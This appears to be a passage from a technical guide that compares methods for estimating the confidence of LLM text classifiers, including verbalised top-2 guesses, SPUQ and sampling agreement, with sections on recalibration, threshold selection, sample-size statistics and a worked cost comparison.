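Results within the study give some idea of how much SPUQ's AUROC might fall if it used exact matching instead of graded similarity. Semantic entropy sorts five answers into groups, so it has at most seven possible values, and its AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.761. Deg and SNNE also check whether one answer implies another but keep the degree of similarity instead of forming groups, and they reached 0.782 and 0.781. If SPUQ lost as much, its AUROC would fall from 0.776 to about 0.755, not far above that of a single top-2 reply.

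Switching from question answering to classification weakens top-2 less, because its score is still a probability. A known set of labels also removes the risk of a poor second guess, though with only two labels that guess may add little.

### Earlier comparisons

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made one of the first broad comparisons of verbalised confidence and agreement between samples. The original version, from 2023, covered four models and five types of dataset, including commonsense and arithmetic reasoning. They found that agreement usually did better than verbalised confidence, and that top-k, one of their verbalised prompts, improved calibration. In the published abstract, however, they conclude that no technique consistently outperformed the others and that all of them struggled with questions requiring professional knowledge.

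In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) asked models for a single confidence from 0 to 100 and compared it with agreement among five sampled answers. They tested Qwen1.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on single-answer questions from Natural Questions, GSM8K and StrategyQA. Agreement had the higher average AUROC on all three datasets, but its lead was much smaller on StrategyQA, where every answer is true or false.

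Besides their GSM8K figures, Nan and colleagues report results for Natural Questions, where agreement also ranked above verbalised confidence. For verbalised confidence, they describe asking the model for one percentage, not a list of guesses. Their verbalised results on a set of harder mathematics problems are identical for Llama3-8B and GPT-4o on all three measures. This suggests a copying error, so the table below omits those results.

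*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, by Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, compared a single stated confidence with the average similarity of five answers, using the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Similarity ranked answers better on both TriviaQA and SQuAD, where the answer is a short passage from a given text.

| Study | Questions and models | Verbalised prompt | AUROC, verbalised | AUROC, agreement |
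|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Yoo and Lee | GSM8K, five models | Single number | 0.638 | 0.927 |
| Yang, Yoo and Lee | Natural Questions, five models | Single number | 0.652 | 0.810 |
| Yang, Yoo and Lee | StrategyQA (true/false), five models | Single number | 0.583 | 0.645 |
| Nan and colleagues | Natural Questions, Llama3-8B | Single number | 0.613 | 0.745 |
| Nan and colleagues | Natural Questions, GPT-4o | Single number | 0.641 | 0.693 |
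| Hobelsberger and colleagues | SQuAD, Llama 3.2 3B | Single number | 0.573 | 0.758 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | Single number | 0.700 | 0.793 |
| Wang and Zhang | Three open-ended sets, four models | Top-2 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| Wang and Zhang | TruthfulQA (multiple-choice), four models | Top-2 | 0.800 | 0.692 |

The agreement column shows semantic entropy scores for Wang and Zhang because that is the only sampling method they ran on both kinds of question. No score in the column comes from SPUQ.

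Yang, Yoo and Lee also wrote 2,042 questions that each require several answers, such as naming all the judges on a television programme. These questions resemble classification in which a text can have several labels, such as a complaint about both billing and delivery. Agreement had nearly the same average AUROC on single-answer questions (0.787) as on the new ones (0.781), while stated confidence fell from 0.624 to 0.594.

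### Why the results disagree

The task explains much of the disagreement. Yang, Yoo and Lee used the same models on every task, but agreement's lead was 0.289 on mathematics, 0.158 on Natural Questions and 0.062 on true/false questions. Agreement is weaker evidence when a question has only one possible wrong answer, because wrong samples then always match. It can still be useful when few answers are possible, though this varies by model. On StrategyQA, agreement led by 0.163 with GPT-4, but stated confidence led by 0.020 with Mistral-7B.

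Asking for one stated confidence instead of two guesses explains less of agreement's lead. In Wang and Zhang's study, top-2 had an AUROC 0.025 higher than a single stated confidence on open-ended questions and 0.043 higher on multiple-choice ones. Adding 0.025 to the AUROC of stated confidence for Yang, Yoo and Lee's models would still leave agreement ahead by about 0.13 on Natural Questions, while adding 0.043 would cut its lead on StrategyQA to about 0.02. This estimate is rough because a second guess may help those older models more or less than it helped the newer ones in Wang and Zhang's study.

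Newer models also seem to state more informative confidences. On TruthfulQA, Wang and Zhang found an AUROC of 0.758 for a single stated confidence and 0.692 for semantic entropy. Tao and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-32B, where a vote over ten answers reached 0.783 and a single stated confidence 0.689. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and recent models, so neither question format nor model age determines which method ranks higher. The vote used twice as many runs as semantic entropy, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning rather than the popular misconceptions covered by TruthfulQA.

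Many comparisons also measure agreement across several answers but take stated confidence from only one. When Wang and Zhang averaged the single stated confidence from each of five runs on open-ended questions, the AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.808, above all 11 sampling methods. A user who already plans to pay for five runs can ask for a confidence in each at little extra cost, which may improve the ranking considerably.

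Extra runs may help less on yes/no questions. On BoolQ, Hobelsberger and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.646 from one stated confidence and 0.636 from combining five. When all five answers agree, their method assigns a score of 1.00 regardless of the stated confidences. They don't report a BoolQ result for agreement alone, which would have been the closest match to binary classification.

SPUQ looks much better than a single top-2 reply on ECE but only slightly better on AUROC. Its advantage on ECE came mostly from questions that the models often got wrong. A user with enough labelled examples could probably remove much of that advantage by rescaling the scores.

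The benefit of a second guess varies by task even for the same model. *Probability is Not Enough* tested three of Wang and Zhang's four models on problems from recent mathematics competitions. The table gives averages over four competitions. The study did not include an agreement score.

| Model | AUROC, single number | AUROC, top-2 | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
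| Qwen3-4B | 0.820 | 0.737 | 43.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.823 | 0.863 | 54.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.837 | 0.843 | 57.5% | 44.9% |

The top-2 prompt ranked answers better than the single-number prompt with Qwen3-30B, about equally well with DeepSeek-V3.2 and worse with Qwen3-4B. It also lowered accuracy with all three models, most of all with DeepSeek-V3.2. But on Wang and Zhang's open-ended questions, the two verbalised prompts had almost the same average accuracy. Working out a second answer to a competition problem may take effort away from the first, which is less of a concern when the prompt already lists the possible labels.

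## Testing the methods on one's own labelled data

Whether top-k or SPUQ works better for a particular classifier depends on the model, the labels and the texts. The user can find out by running both on texts whose correct labels are known:

1. Fix the list of labels, their order in the prompt and the label that each method will return.
2. Split the labelled texts into a tuning set and a test set.
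3. Run every method on the same texts with the same model, and save every reply.
4. Match up methods that cost about the same.
5. Recalibrate the scores and choose a threshold on the tuning set.
6. Apply both, unchanged, to the test set and compare the results there.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The label checked for correctness must be the same label that was scored. Kim and Kang (2026) call this the alignment rule in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. SPUQ scores the label the model gives in response to the original prompt, while top-k scores the label the model rates highest, so the two methods may score different labels for the same review.

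Because top-k can change the labels, the user also has to compare accuracy. Suppose that with a plain prompt the model labels 400 of 500 texts correctly, with an AUROC of 0.70. With a longer prompt, it gets 20 of those 400 wrong but gives these new errors the lowest scores. Compared with the texts still labelled correctly, the 100 old errors have an AUROC of 0.70 and the 20 new ones have 1.00, so the overall AUROC is (100 × 0.70 + 20 × 1.00)/120, or 0.75. AUROC has risen by 0.05 while accuracy has fallen from 80% to 76%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* reports a figure that reflects both, the share of texts a system can label automatically within a fixed error rate. AUARC also reflects both if the user calculates it with stepwise interpolation.

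Near-identical texts, such as several messages from one customer, should all go into the same set. Otherwise the test set contains texts that the user has in effect already tuned on.

SPUQ should be compared with a version of top-k that costs about the same. In the earlier worked example, SPUQ with five reworded instructions costs about 6 times as much as a plain label, and a top-2 reply costs 1.4 times as much, so the closest match is the average of four top-2 replies. Six runs of the unchanged prompt at SPUQ's temperature are also worth including, because comparing them with SPUQ shows how much altering the prompt contributes.

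### How many labelled texts the comparison needs

The AUROC from a test set is only an estimate. Hanley and McNeil published a common approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong labels, it is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_c-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_w-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_c\,n_w}$$

The table applies this to an AUROC of 0.70.

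| Test texts | Accuracy | Wrong labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 0.042 |
| 500 | 80% | 100 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 95% | 25 | 0.046 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 400 | 0.013 |

With 500 texts and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.75, so a gap of 0.03 between two methods may be due to chance. The third row shows that the number of errors matters as much as the number of texts. A very accurate classifier needs a larger test set because there are fewer errors to rank.

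A paired bootstrap takes into account that both methods label the same texts, and that texts hard for one are often hard for the other. A program draws 500 texts at random from the 500 test texts, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates both AUROCs on this sample and subtracts one from the other. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the gap between the methods may be due to chance. The same procedure works for accuracy or for the share of labels accepted.

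If the two AUROC estimates have the same standard error and a correlation of $r$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \text{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With 500 texts, the standard error of the gap between the two methods is 0.037 with no correlation, 0.027 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.017 with 0.8. Even at 0.8, the 95% interval around an observed gap of 0.03 runs from −0.003 to 0.063. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03, the user would need about 3,100 test texts at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1,200 at 0.8.

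Differences in AUROC between confidence scores often mislead, as Kim and Kang found when they compared stated confidence with token probabilities. They tested 20 combinations of model and question-answering dataset, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. In 13 of them, the score with the higher AUROC changed when they used a different prompt to read the token probabilities. Paired bootstrap intervals supported only eight of these reversals.

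### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often labels with that score are correct. Platt scaling does this with two numbers fitted on the tuning set:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(c)=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For the ten film reviews, $a = 0.54$ and $b = -0.21$ change the scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 to 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50, which match the observed accuracies. Unanimous votes and stated confidences of 100% give a score of 1.00, whose logit is infinite, so the user has to replace them with a slightly lower value, such as 0.99.

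If $a$ is positive, the mapping keeps the scores in the same order. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that any strictly increasing mapping leaves AUROC unchanged, because every threshold on the new scores accepts the same texts as some threshold on the old ones. A poor ECE is therefore not a reason to reject a method if labelled data are available.

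Temperature scaling of a single score is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero, so it can't move a score from above 0.50 to below it. This matters when a weak model is nearly always confident. Shen tested 11 small open models on two multiple-choice exams. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the school science questions correctly. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE on those questions from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

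Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Suppose 65% of the labels scored 0.70 are correct, but only 60% of those scored 0.80, and the two groups are the same size. The method merges the groups and gives both a score of 0.625. It suits scores whose errors follow no simple curve, but merging leaves the user fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3. AUROC can also change slightly, because merged scores are tied.

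With a few hundred texts, Platt scaling is a safer default than isotonic regression, which more easily fits chance patterns in a small tuning set. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) advises against isotonic regression for small datasets for this reason. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling had the lower ECE in all four comparisons on stated confidence, including 0.008 against 0.075 for one model on trivia questions. However, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE more on mathematics questions.

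Recalibrated scores can also bunch together. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness. Platt scaling often cut ECE from above 0.40 to about 0.03, but it moved most scores close to the model's average accuracy. They conclude that temperature scaling is better because it keeps the scores apart, but their own figures don't support this well. For one model's stated confidence, the Brier score was better after Platt scaling (0.157) than after temperature scaling (0.250), and a strictly increasing Platt mapping keeps the scores in the same order. The narrow range mostly shows that the original scores contained little information. Still, a user who needs scores of at least 0.90 may find that no label reaches that threshold.

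### Recalibrating a whole set of verbalised probabilities

When a model states a probability for every label, temperature scaling can adjust them all together, but the standard formula takes unscaled values called logits and converts them to probabilities with a function called softmax. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that entering the stated probabilities instead flattens them, because softmax is then applied to numbers that are already probabilities. A stated probability of 1 becomes 0.73 with two labels and 0.23 with ten.

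Their solution is to take the logarithm of each probability first, which is equivalent to

$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

This is the power rule that Tian and colleagues used. With $\tau = 1.5$, probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The formula also makes the probabilities sum to 1. A stated probability of 0 has no logarithm, so the user has to choose a small positive number to replace it.

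Wang, Szarvas and colleagues tested this on three text classification tasks: film reviews (two labels), emotions (six) and requests to a voice assistant (60). The table gives ECE before and after scaling.

| Model | Film reviews | Emotions | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.037 / 0.031 | 0.071 / 0.033 | 0.145 / 0.072 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.052 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.039 | 0.111 / 0.078 |
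| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.034 / 0.018 | 0.169 / 0.049 | 0.153 / 0.100 |

ECE fell in every case, but it was still at least 0.07 with 60 labels. For Claude 3 Sonnet on emotions, the negative log-likelihood, which also penalises confident errors, worsened from 2.106 to 2.301. The Brier score is therefore worth checking as well as ECE.

With three or more labels, this formula can change the order of the texts by top score. Suppose one text has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. With $\tau = 0.5$, the top score of the first stays at 0.50, while that of the second rises from 0.48 to 0.63. AUROC may then go up or down. Applying Platt scaling to the top score alone avoids this, and it also works when a top-2 reply leaves most labels without a probability.

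### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule is to set the confidence threshold equal to the target accuracy, but this fails when the scores are overconfident. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), GPT-4 judged pairs of texts with a threshold of 0.85 and a target of 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, GPT-4 never reached the target.

Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target on the tuning set is better but still optimistic, because a threshold can pass by luck. A Clopper–Pearson bound gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the errors observed. If none of $n$ accepted labels is wrong, the 95% bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. With ten accepted labels and no errors, the bound is still 26%. Getting it below 10% takes 29 accepted labels with no errors, and getting it below 5% takes 59.

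Each extra threshold tried raises the chance that one passes by luck. Shen therefore divides the permitted 5% risk of a false guarantee by the number of thresholds tried. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) instead tests thresholds from the strictest downwards and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full 5%. However, if the strictest threshold accepts only ten texts, that is too few to pass the test, and the search ends immediately. The user can decide in advance to start at a threshold that accepts at least 60 texts, or use several starting points and divide the 5% between them, as *I-CALM* (2026) does.

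Strict guarantees need a lot of data. With 200 labelled questions per exam and an error limit of 20%, Shen's procedure found a qualifying threshold for only three of 22 combinations of model and exam. At a limit of 10%, it found none, although one model answered 91.8% of the science questions correctly.

The same tuning set can be used to fit Platt scaling and choose the threshold, because Platt scaling doesn't change which texts each threshold accepts. This doesn't hold for isotonic regression or for tuning SPUQ's settings, so both need their own labelled texts.

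A threshold is valid only for the task on which the user chose it. When Shen applied thresholds from the science exam to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% error limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Accepting only confident labels can also distort later analysis. Wang, Deng and Yang used GPT-5-nano to classify sentences from US central bank minutes by whether they favoured tighter monetary policy, then estimated how this stance varied with inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with all the model's labels. Keeping only labels with confidence above 90 reduced it further, to 0.026.

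### Faults to look for

| Fault | Sign in the saved replies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores share one value | A small change in threshold greatly changes the share accepted | Average several replies or ask for two decimals |
| Unanimous wrong answers | Labels scored 1.00 are hardly more accurate than the rest | Read these errors and clarify the label definitions |
| Paraphrases alter the correct label | A person labels the paraphrase differently from the original | Reword only the instructions |
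| Unparseable replies | Some replies contain no valid label or number | Correct the format and send the remaining texts to a person |
| Confidence shifts with wording | An equivalent prompt changes the average score | Keep the prompt fixed and recalibrate after any edit |

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues found that asking for two decimal places helped with film reviews, where Claude 3 Sonnet had otherwise mostly used multiples of 0.1. Asking for the extra decimal also reversed the label on two reviews, so it needs the same accuracy check as any other change to the prompt.

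Even a small rate of bad paraphrases affects SPUQ's scores. If 10% of paraphrases change the correct label and SPUQ uses five per text, all five keep the correct label for only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of texts. SPUQ would then give even a perfect classifier a score of 1.00 on little more than half of the texts.

A reply that breaks the required format can still contain a usable confidence score. Llama3.2-1B followed Shen's format in only 27.7% of replies, but a more lenient program recovered a usable score from 71.6%.

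The wording of both the prompt and the answer matters. Kim and Kang gave models a correct trivia answer in two accepted forms and asked for the probability that it was right. On average, the models gave the dataset's standard form a probability 0.114 higher than they gave the first alternative listed. Label names might have a similar effect, so the user could test "unfavourable" in place of "negative". A recalibration fitted with one wording may not work with another. When Kim and Kang fitted one to token probabilities under one prompt and applied it under another, the Brier score rose in all 20 combinations, by about 0.05 to 0.15 on average.

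A confidence score may also depend only on the text and not on the label the model chose. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulated a score that reflected the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer, and this score still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. In real models, stated confidence changed little between answers with different meanings. The study didn't test sampling methods, so it provides no such evidence about SPUQ. Such a score can still show which texts to review, but it can't help choose between two labels. To check for this problem, the user can supply the second-best label and ask for its probability. If both labels get 0.90, the score is of little use for judging either one.

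### A worked decision

Suppose a company routes customer messages to five departments and requires at least 90% of automatically routed messages to reach the right one. It has 800 labelled messages, 300 for tuning and 500 for testing. A human review costs 50 cents and a misrouted message costs $1. SPUQ uses five reworded instructions. The model costs come from the earlier calculation for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and all the other figures are invented.

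| | One top-2 reply | Four top-2 replies, averaged | SPUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all messages | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ECE before / after Platt scaling | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
| Messages accepted | 42% | 50% | 46% |
| Accuracy, accepted messages | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Model cost per 100,000 messages | $117 | $468 | $510 |
| Human reviews | $29,000 | $25,000 | $27,000 |
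| Misrouted messages | $3,360 | $4,000 | $3,680 |
| Total | $32,477 | $29,468 | $31,190 |

SPUQ has the best ECE before recalibration, but Platt scaling removes that advantage. Averaging four top-2 replies raises the share of messages accepted by 8 percentage points over a single reply, with a paired bootstrap interval of 4 to 12 points. Even a 4-point gain would save $2,000 in reviews, well above the extra $351 in model costs and $320 in errors.

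The company can also accept 4 points more with the averaged replies than with SPUQ, but the interval is −0.3 to 8.3, so the two methods may be equally good. It chooses the averaged replies because they cost slightly less to run and the test showed no sign that SPUQ would save more reviews. If it had compared SPUQ only with a single top-2 reply, it would have chosen SPUQ and paid about $1,700 more per 100,000 messages on these figures.
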